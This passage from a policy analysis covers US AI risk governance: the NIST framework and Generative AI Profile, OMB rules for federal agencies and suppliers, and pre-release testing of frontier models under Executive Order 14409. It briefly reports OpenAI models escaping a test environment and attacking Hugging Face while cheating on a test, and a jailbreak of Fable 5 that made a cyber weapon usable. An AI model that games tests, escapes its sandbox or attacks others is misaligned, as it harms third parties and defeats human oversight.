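| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, and sensitive facts that a model infers about people |
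| Environmental impacts | The energy and other resources needed to train and run models |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse results for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike |
| Human-AI configuration | People who trust a system too much or too little, or grow emotionally attached to it |
| Information integrity | False or misleading information on a large scale, whether deliberate or not |
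| Information security | Help with cyberattacks, and attacks on the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, among others |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from other companies that nobody has checked properly |

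The benefits chatbot's false refusals are examples of confabulation, better known as "hallucination". Some commenters on the draft objected that "hallucination" attributes human traits to software.

NIST's list of twelve risks does not include loss of control, one of the four risks that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must always assess. NIST deliberately left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That was defensible in July 2024, but two years later OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. The discussion of biological weapons is also out of date. It relies on studies that found the models of the time helped little more than a search engine, and those results can't be applied to the models of December 2026.

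The Profile contains 212 suggested actions, attached to 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories. Each action has a code and is tagged with the risks it addresses. GV-1.3-002, for example, is the second action under subcategory 1.3 of the Govern function, and its tags include confabulation. It recommends setting minimum performance thresholds and checking them before approving a release, as the benefits agency did.

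Only 18 actions carry that tag, while about 70 carry the one for information integrity. The public working group behind the Profile concentrated on tracing where content comes from, governance, incident disclosure, and testing before release, which includes red-teaming. An organisation worried mainly about wrong answers will therefore find less help than it might expect from the Profile's length. The most useful actions for the benefits agency are to compare the chatbot's output with known correct answers, check the sources it cites, and avoid drawing conclusions from a few anecdotes. NIST also warns that a model that passes a professional exam may still be unreliable in that profession.

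For each subcategory, the Profile names the kinds of work it concerns, such as development or deployment, but organisations must decide which actions apply to them. The laboratory and the benefits agency might divide them like this:

| Subject | Laboratory, as developer | Benefits agency, as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Document how it selected the data, and check the data for bias, private information and weapons knowledge | Read what the laboratory has published about the model |
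| Testing | Test for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, before release and regularly afterwards | Test again for its own use, especially after fine-tuning the model or connecting it to the agency's documents |
| Release | Consider releasing the model in stages | Define acceptable uses, and consider telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Failures | Track errors and near misses, and tell customers about incidents | Keep a fallback, such as caseworkers who can take over |

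NIST says everyone involved shares responsibility for a trustworthy system, but the Profile does not require the laboratory to do its share. The Blueprint leaves the same gap when it refers to "designers, developers, and deployers".

### How voluntary guidance gains force

A contract can close much of that gap. The Profile suggests that customers' contracts set quality and security standards, give the customer a right to evaluate the supplier's processes, require notice of serious incidents, and assign liability clearly. If the laboratory signs such a contract with the benefits agency and then conceals an incident, the agency can sue for breach of contract. A large agency may well get these terms, but a small charity that accepts the laboratory's standard terms online almost certainly will not.

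State law can also reward compliance. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a few intentional misuses of AI. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the latest version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The Profile remains voluntary, but a company that ignores it may lose this defence. Because the Act refers to the latest version, NIST could change what companies need to do to qualify by revising the Profile.

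Companies can also make the framework binding on their own staff. If a bank's internal policy forbids releasing any chatbot that exceeds a set error rate, a product manager who releases one anyway can be disciplined, although no law requires the limit. This works only if senior managers support it. NIST acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself create the right incentives.

### Revision since 2025

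In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. NIST (2026) listed this among its tasks in a March presentation, and the framework's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, carried a notice that version 1.0 was "being revised". The draft of version 2.0 followed on 9 December 2026. Version 1.0 remains current until NIST adopts a final text.

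NIST changes the first digit of a version number only for a major revision, so the move from 1.0 to 2.0 indicates more than a few deletions. The four functions appear to remain, since the graphic NIST published with the announcement still shows all of them.

The deletions the White House asked for would remove little from the functions in version 1.0. No category or subcategory in those functions mentions misinformation or climate change. One category concerns diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce, and one subcategory concerns environmental impact. The Profile would lose far more if NIST applied the same instruction to it, because about a third of its actions address information integrity. Some of these actions would be worth keeping under any administration because they are ordinary quality control, such as checking a benefits chatbot's answers against the official rules.

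In April 2026, NIST published a concept note for a profile that will guide critical infrastructure operators on managing AI risks. It has not published a profile for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without waiting for instructions at each step. Schlenoff, a specialist in robotics standards, noted in slides for a 2026 keynote that an AI Agent Standards Initiative had launched in February but that no consensus standards for agents existed yet. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to limit them, open for comment until 18 December.

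Companies also lack settled practices for handling AI incidents. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on the subject in May. According to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's future work includes updating its cybersecurity incident response guidelines and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. A benefits agency, for example, needs to know who is responsible for what when its chatbot starts giving wrong answers after the developer updates the model.

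### Whether adopting it changes outcomes

There is very little public evidence that organisations using the framework cause less harm than those that do not. In 2023 NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure whether AI systems become more trustworthy, to future work, and encouraged users to evaluate their own progress. NIST mostly expected the framework to improve processes, for example through clearer documentation and explicit decisions about whether to release a system, but an organisation could make these improvements and still release a chatbot that misleads people.

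Testing whether the framework reduces incidents would be difficult. Careful organisations are probably more likely to adopt it, so adopters might have fewer incidents even if it had no effect. "Adoption" can also mean anything from applying all 72 subcategories to citing the framework in a policy document. Researchers could get a better answer by randomly choosing which of several similar agencies get help applying it, then comparing how often the agencies' chatbots give wrong answers.

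## Risk rules for US federal agencies and their AI suppliers

NIST's framework is optional, but OMB's rules bind federal agencies. The agencies still decide which of their AI uses are risky enough to need the minimum practices, so the rules' effect depends heavily on how agencies interpret OMB's test.

### From two categories to one

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, was the first version of these rules. It had two overlapping categories of AI. Rights-impacting AI affected a particular person's or organisation's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. Safety-impacting AI could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. A program that screened tenants was rights-impacting, one that controlled a dam was safety-impacting,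 and one that diagnosed patients was both.

OMB's memo M-25-21 merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" that significantly affect rights or safety. Suppose an agency handles disability claims with one program that scores each claim and another that corrects the spelling in officials' letters. If officials normally follow the scores, only the scoring program is high-impact.

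M-25-21 lists 15 kinds of AI use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including controlling traffic systems, diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding who gets federal benefits, and screening applicants for federal jobs. The longer 2024 lists also covered detecting emotions, imitating someone's voice without consent, catching students who cheat, and advising on child custody. These uses can still be high-impact under the general definition, but agencies no longer have to presume they are.

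The presumption is also weaker. In 2024 it applied to any listed use in which AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Now it applies only when AI serves as a principal basis for a decision, so an agency must decide whether the AI plays that role, which is the hardest part of classifying a use, before the presumption applies.

M-25-21 also makes the presumption easier for an agency to rebut. Under M-24-10, only the agency's chief AI officer could rebut it, and only after a documented risk assessment of the particular system. The officer then had to tell OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, another official can make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the document only if it asks. The chief AI officer can overrule the decision at any time. The agency must still publish a summary of its reasons.

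FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes two critics of the test. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution calls it "extremely narrow". Friedler, who worked on the 2024 rules, says it is often hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, because most risky systems inform a person who then decides. Friedler thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would be clearer but might cover the spelling program. The 2024 phrase "significantly influence" was probably a better compromise.

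### What agencies must do for high-impact uses

M-25-21 has seven minimum practices. Most come from M-24-10, in a shorter and usually looser form.

| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test in conditions close to real use. Do not use the AI unless the results show that it brings the expected benefits and that the agency can control the risks | Test, and plan how to reduce risks, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes |
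| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, benefits, risks and quality of the data. Do not use the AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweigh the risks | Record much the same, plus costs and dates for reassessment. An official signs to accept the risk |
| Independent review | A separate practice | Part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Monitor continuously, with human review and new tests at least once a year | Monitor continuously, with periodic human review "where feasible" |
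| Training | Train operators to interpret the output and to resist trusting it too much | Train operators to interpret the output and manage its risks |
| Human oversight | Identify decisions the AI may not make without extra oversight | Provide oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Appeals | Offer human reconsideration where practicable (rights-impacting AI only) | Offer human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
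| Feedback | Consult affected communities (rights-impacting AI only) | Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities between groups, and stop if the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination (rights-impacting AI only) | No separate practice, though impact assessments and monitoring must consider civil rights |
| Notice | Tell people about the AI, and tell them if it leads to a decision against them | Dropped |
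| Opt-out | Let people choose a human alternative where practicable (rights-impacting AI only) | Dropped, except in pilots |

The signature is an improvement because it identifies someone who must answer for the decision. The 2025 version also extends appeals to AI that affects only safety, but it leaves out the 2024 advice to look for further practices in NIST's framework and the Blueprint.

The most damaging omission is probably a requirement to notify people when AI contributes to a decision about them. Agencies must offer an appeal when appropriate, but people who do not know AI was involved have little reason to ask for a human to check its work. Agencies still publish inventories of their AI uses, but few people whose benefits stop will think to look there.

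The change to the rule on disparities is harder to judge. Its supporters can point out that discrimination law still applies and that M-25-21 tells agencies to plan for reducing unlawful discrimination. But an agency that does not compare results between groups may never notice that it is breaking that law.

### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

M-24-10 gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to follow the minimum practices or stop using the AI, with extensions of up to a year. M-25-21 replaced that deadline with 3 April 2026.

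A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". For example, an agency that uses AI to spot wildfires might waive an independent review that would keep the system offline during the fire season. The officer must explain the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary.

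M-25-21 also exempts pilots "of limited scale and duration" if the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should apply the minimum practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt in and out. The memorandum does not say how large or long a pilot can be, so an agency could run one for a year and argue that it qualifies.

### The deadline of April 2026

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. Of those that answered, the Department of Veterans Affairs had by far the most to do. It completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review breast exams and colonoscopies, and retired four others or returned them to development. The Department of Labor also reported full compliance, but it had only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal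 information from documents.

Some agencies' statements did not fully match their inventories. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the agency had not finished the monitoring procedures or the independent review. The State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.

Other agencies reclassified systems as no longer high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with its AI records-management system, and its one remaining deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools, which had been its only deployed high-impact uses. The department's decision may well have been correct, since a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But when an agency reclassifies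 a system just before a deadline, outsiders can't tell whether it is correcting a mistake or avoiding the work of compliance.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security did not respond to FedScoop and had not posted updated inventories. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said this was no excuse because everyone knew the deadline was coming. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

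M-25-21 sets no penalty for missing the deadline, so much of the pressure to comply comes from Congress, journalists and agencies' internal watchdogs. The Small Business Administration, for example, had identified no high-impact uses by April. In September its inspector general said the agency needed to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

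### What the inventories count

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies (GovExec, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026).

Both outlets put the growth since 2024 at 105 per cent, while FedScoop puts it at nearly 70 per cent. The figures probably differ because they start from different totals. GovExec counts 1,757 uses in 2024, but *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) gives 2,133 for the start of 2025. Some of the growth comes from fuller reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, mainly because the agency began to include research and development.

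Agencies classified about 12 per cent of the uses in the 2025 inventory, or roughly 430, as high-impact. In 2024, about 16 per cent were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The 2025 inventory also lists 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that agencies decided were not. Many agencies justified this by saying that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision.

Waivers are rare so far. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document search tool. The department classifies the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

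Generative AI has spread especially fast. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that reported uses of generative AI at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. OMB's deputy director, Eric Ueland, said that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the large agencies had each made a major chatbot available to at least 10,000 employees.

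The number of uses listed in agency inventories is not a reliable measure of how much agencies use general chatbots. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies report some widely used commercial AI in consolidated form rather than use by use. A caseworker who pastes a benefits claim into a general chatbot and follows its advice has arguably created a high-impact use, but it may never appear in the agency's inventory. M-25-21 requires each agency to write a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI, and that policy may be the main safeguard in such a case.

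### How the rules reach suppliers

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) covers contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025 and older contracts that agencies have extended since then. It does not cover common commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text.

Before buying an AI system, an agency must work out, as far as practicable, whether it is likely to have high-impact uses. If so, it should say this in the solicitation and tell suppliers what documentation it will need. It must also test the systems on offer to the greatest extent practicable. The contract must then:

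- ensure compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact uses;
- let the agency test the system regularly, with its own data, which the supplier should not be able to see;
- forbid the supplier to train commercially available AI on the agency's non-public data without its explicit consent.

OMB also encourages agencies to require that suppliers meet performance standards before releasing a new version and restore the old version if the new one fails. A software firm that accepts this term would need a similar promise from the laboratory whose model it uses.

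M-25-22 describes the high-impact test using thephrase "the primary basis" for a decision, whereas M-25-21 uses "a principal basis". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so a purchasing officer who reads only M-25-22 could apply too narrow a test.

### "Unbiased AI principles" for language models

In July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, put it into effect that December. The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires language models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

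These rules apply to every language model an agency buys, whether or not the use is high-impact. National security systems are exempt, and so are models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source licence. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Agencies must request four things from every supplier of a language model:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test results;
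- resources that help people use the model properly, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency can ask for more if it needs to, such as when a chatbot will serve the public. It can request the results of bias tests, the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, and information about red-teaming for biased output. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with foreign regulations, which could include the EU's AI Act. But agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as the model's weights.

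OMB wants contracts to make eligibility and payment conditional on meeting these requirements, so that an agency can terminate the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) added the principles to its mandatory purchasing policy, with rules on internal controls, documentation and contract terms.

The administration defends the memorandum by arguing that the public will trust government AI more if it is accurate and nonpartisan. Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* links the order to concerns that language models could undermine Republican and conservative causes. People who don't share those concerns can still think that a government should know how a model was tested before thousands of officials rely on it. The minimum documents also take little work to provide, since developers often have most of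 them already.

Hickok, who has campaigned for stricter rules on government purchases of AI, supports these aims but thinks the memorandum is too weak to achieve them. Suppliers largely evaluate themselves, and because OMB does not specify how detailed a model card must be, a vague one may be enough. Until an agency extends an existing contract, it has to amend it only "to the extent practicable." xAI's contract to supply its Grok model for $0.42 per agency, for instance, runs for 18 months from September 2025.

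Grok is also Hickok's main example of poor enforcement. Civil society groups, including Hickok's own, told OMB that the model had promoted a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust denial talking points. As of March 2026, the administration was still expanding its use of Grok.

Two of Hickok's other criticisms are less convincing. One is that M-26-04 does not require independent evaluation, but M-25-22 still gives agencies the right to test most of the AI systems they buy. The other is that complaints about a model go to its supplier instead of the government, but M-26-04 requires agencies to let their own staff report violations. It makes no such provision for the public.

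A deeper problem is how to measure neutrality. A tester can ask a model to argue for and then against a tax cut, and check whether it makes an equal effort each time. This would expose a model that refuses to argue one side, but it would not settle which disputed claims a neutral model should present as facts. An administration that decides this for itself could use the principle to favour its own views.

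### A federal agency buys the CV-ranking tool

M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among its presumed high-impact uses, which seems to cover a federal agency's use of the software firm's CV-ranking tool. However, on 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI for evaluating applicants is generally not high-impact.

According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies that treated all AI in hiring as high-impact. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and logic behind an AI system's work before adopting it, the official's own review justifies the decision.

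Whether this reasoning fits the tool depends on how the agency uses it. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and reading a CV properly takes five minutes. An official who reads only the 50 top-ranked CVs needs about four hours. The tool has then rejected the other 950 applicants without human review, so its ranking is surely a principal basis for those decisions. An official who reads all 1,000 CVs needs about 83 hours. OPM's argument is much stronger in that case, but the tool saves hardly any reading time.

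Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomes clear instructions for agencies but calls OPM's view of applicant evaluations the "most striking example" of what is wrong with the memo. Under that view, an agency would not have to follow the minimum practices for a tool that summarises and recommends candidates, even though the tool will probably have a large influence on who gets the job. Both Anex-Ries and OPM point out that classifying a tool as high-impact does not prevent an agency from using it.

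If the agency classifies the tool as high-impact, it must test the tool, assess its impact, have someone independent review that assessment, and train its recruiters. Rejected applicants should be able to ask for a human review when appropriate. Under M-24-10, the agency would also have had to check whether the tool worked equally well for men and women, and to tell rejected applicants that it had used AI.

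If the agency follows OPM's advice instead, it can skip all seven practices, including assessing how the tool could affect applicants. Discrimination law and the testing terms in M-25-22 still apply. M-26-04 also applies because the tool runs on a language model, so the agency must ask for documents to check that the model is ideologically neutral.

OPM's reasoning also depends on agencies having enough staff to review the AI's work. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an Agriculture Department IT official doubts the department can still do this. If an agency stops reviewing the rankings because it has too few recruiters, OPM's reason for exempting the tool no longer holds, and the agency should reclassify it as high-impact.

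## US federal oversight of frontier models before release

OMB's rules take effect when an agency buys or uses a model, which may be months after the model goes on sale. Since 2023, two administrations have also tried to find out before release what the most capable models can do. The Biden administration ordered companies to report on their training runs. The Trump administration dropped that requirement and later asked companies to provide the models themselves.

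### Reports above 10²⁶ operations

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from industry for national defence. It told the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly meaning general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report:

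- their training plans, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned the model's weights, and how they guarded them against theft;
- the results of red-teaming, which the order defined as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities.

Until the department wrote a technical definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A dense model with a trillion parameters would exceed 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The US threshold was meant for the next generation of models. Probably no model had passed it in 2023, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used only about a fifth as many operations.

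For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations. Such models can be very good at biology while being far smaller than a chatbot. The protein model ESM3, which the EU's systemic-risk rules may not cover, would have exceeded this threshold about tenfold. Unlike the EU's rules, the order's interim test did not depend on whether a model was general-purpose.

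Companies had to report their red-teaming results to the federal government but did not need its permission to release a model, even if the results were bad. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized it.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to find and undo anything done under the old order that hindered American leadership in AI. The reporting duty ended at about the time companies began to exceed its threshold. In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates at more than four times that threshold.

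### Testing by agreement

The government still had early access to some models. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department unit now called CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 the department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports.

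The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can release its model whatever CAISI finds. The Congressional Research Service notes that the first two did not provide for any public account of the testing. Within days of the June 2026 order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

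In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose skill at finding and exploiting software flaws alarmed officials. Press reports cited in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describe months of debate within the administration. A major point of dispute was how long the government should have exclusive access to such models before release. Officials first planned on 90 days, then cut the period to 30 to reassure the industry. President Trump signed the resulting order on 2 June.

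Much of the order concerns defending government networks and critical infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks. Pre-release testing is in section 3 of the text in the Federal Register, which sets out this process:

1. Officials develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides whether a model qualifies. A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still in development.
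3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply.
4. The developer and the government together select these partners, who get early access partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

According to Just Security, the order's text does not support the many summaries that describe the 30 days as a review before public release. If a laboratory gives the government its new model on 1 March, it could share the model from 31 March with selected partners, such as a few banks and power companies. The order sets no date for everyone else's access, so the partners could keep their privileged access indefinitely. It also gives no criteria for choosing them.

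Early access has a clear purpose for cyber capabilities, because a bank that has the model for a few weeks can find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals get the same tool. The order is much less clear about what should happen if the tests go badly. It gives officials no procedure to follow if they conclude that a model is too dangerous to release.

Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

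### One named risk instead of four

The order's test measures only cyber capabilities, while signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must always assess four risks.

| | Order 14110 (2023 to 2025) | Order 14409 (2026) | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data | Classified cyber test | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
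| Main risks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| What the government receives | Reports | Access to the model | Reports, and access to the model on request |
| Compulsory for developers | Yes | No | The Act is, the Code is not |

Under the June order, a model that was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, even if it gave a novice working instructions for a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift from AI safety, which includes making models act on human values, to AI security, which includes protecting models from attackers.

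The best argument for the narrow test is that early access helps defenders more against cyberattacks than against other dangers. A hospital can patch its computers in a month, but it can do little in that time about a model that helps people design pathogens. That is a reason to choose different partners for such a model or to delay it longer, but hardly a reason to leave it untested. CAISI's remit includes biological and chemical weapons, so its agreements may fill part of the gap for the companies that signed them.

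A cyber test also provides little evidence about loss of control. It can show that a model is able to break into a network when told to, but not whether it would do so unprompted. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July did so while trying to cheat on a test, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger power. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a public model available to hundreds of millions of people, and to its cybersecurity model, Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

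The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the danger was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's account, as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a jailbreak (a way around Fable 5's safeguards) that made a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused.

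In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases.

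Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence, but the government should have answered Anthropic's comparison with other models. If GPT-5.5 could do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 would have done little to stop attackers. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to models with comparable abilities. The Pentagon and Anthropic were already in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk, so people were bound to suspect a grudge.

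CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the withdrawal also took tools away from people who protect computer systems. Companies with products built on the models had no warning. If the software firm had run its CV-ranking tool on Fable 5, the tool would have stopped working on a Friday evening because of a dispute over hacking.

Commerce let a small group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. Both models were back in general use on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

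### GPT-5.6 and the request to wait

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but that day it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. The company said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

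OpenAI did this in response to a request, and no letter or export control forced it to. The request came two weeks after a competitor had lost its best models for refusing one.

### A framework that companies had to memorise

A White House official told Axios that officials had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official did not claim that the framework was classified, but said the White House did not have to broadcast it just because it was unclassified. Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reports that company staff could read the final version at a meeting in early August but could not scan or photograph it, so they are essentially working from memory.

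The public knows about the framework from people who attended such meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. This scope could be wider than the order's cyber test or equivalent to it. During the government's 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. The government wants versions close to the finished product.

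Testing a nearly finished model makes sense, because safeguards and late training can change what users can do with it. But it also means officials may first see a dangerous model a few weeks before its planned launch, when changing it is most expensive.

The framework excludes open models and cannot be used to restrict them after release. The EU, by contrast, withholds its open-source exemption from models with systemic risk. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, who said the framework was never the right tool for open Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. He is surely right that their developers would not submit them voluntarily. But an American company can also release a powerful model openly, and the framework gives officials no access to it before release.

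Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a concern that secrecy could reduce participation in the voluntary scheme, because companies that officials did not brief may know too little about it to join. The good reasons for keeping the test questions secret do not apply to the rest of the framework. De Mooy points out that under encryption export rules, the government published the key lengths that triggered controls but kept its assessment methods classified.

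The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers. The White House has since gone further than testing. Its Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Order 14409 does not require developers to do this.

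### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together amount to one. The administration decides which models to examine, who gets them early and when the public may have them. Critics on the right largely agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market group, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in an interview with Semafor. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, presents the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirming a prediction of such a regime that its author made when the President signed the order.

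The administration maintains that participation is voluntary. Section 3(c) disclaims licensing, and the White House official still called the framework voluntary in August. Sacks presents the export control as a last resort against one uncooperative company.

The two episodes support the critics to different degrees. Fable 5 was already on sale when Commerce acted, so that case resembles a product recall more than a refused licence. The GPT-5.6 case is closer to licensing, because OpenAI had the model ready and waited for the government's approval to launch it widely. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen the possible consequences of refusing. One such case would be weak evidence of a system, and the secrecy makes it hard to count others. However, in December Hashim and colleagues were still describing approval before release as the administration's approach.

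If this is licensing, it lacks the published standard and set appeals procedure that usually make licensing tolerable to companies. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* therefore calls it the worst version of a licensing regime, but accepts that truly dangerous models probably do need government oversight. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main fear is abuse, such as an administration secretly letting only one political party use a new model before an election.

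De Mooy's proposed remedy would keep most of the current process but limit the length of reviews. When time ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. This would put the burden on the government, but a dangerous model could be released because the testers were too slow.

### What authority the government has

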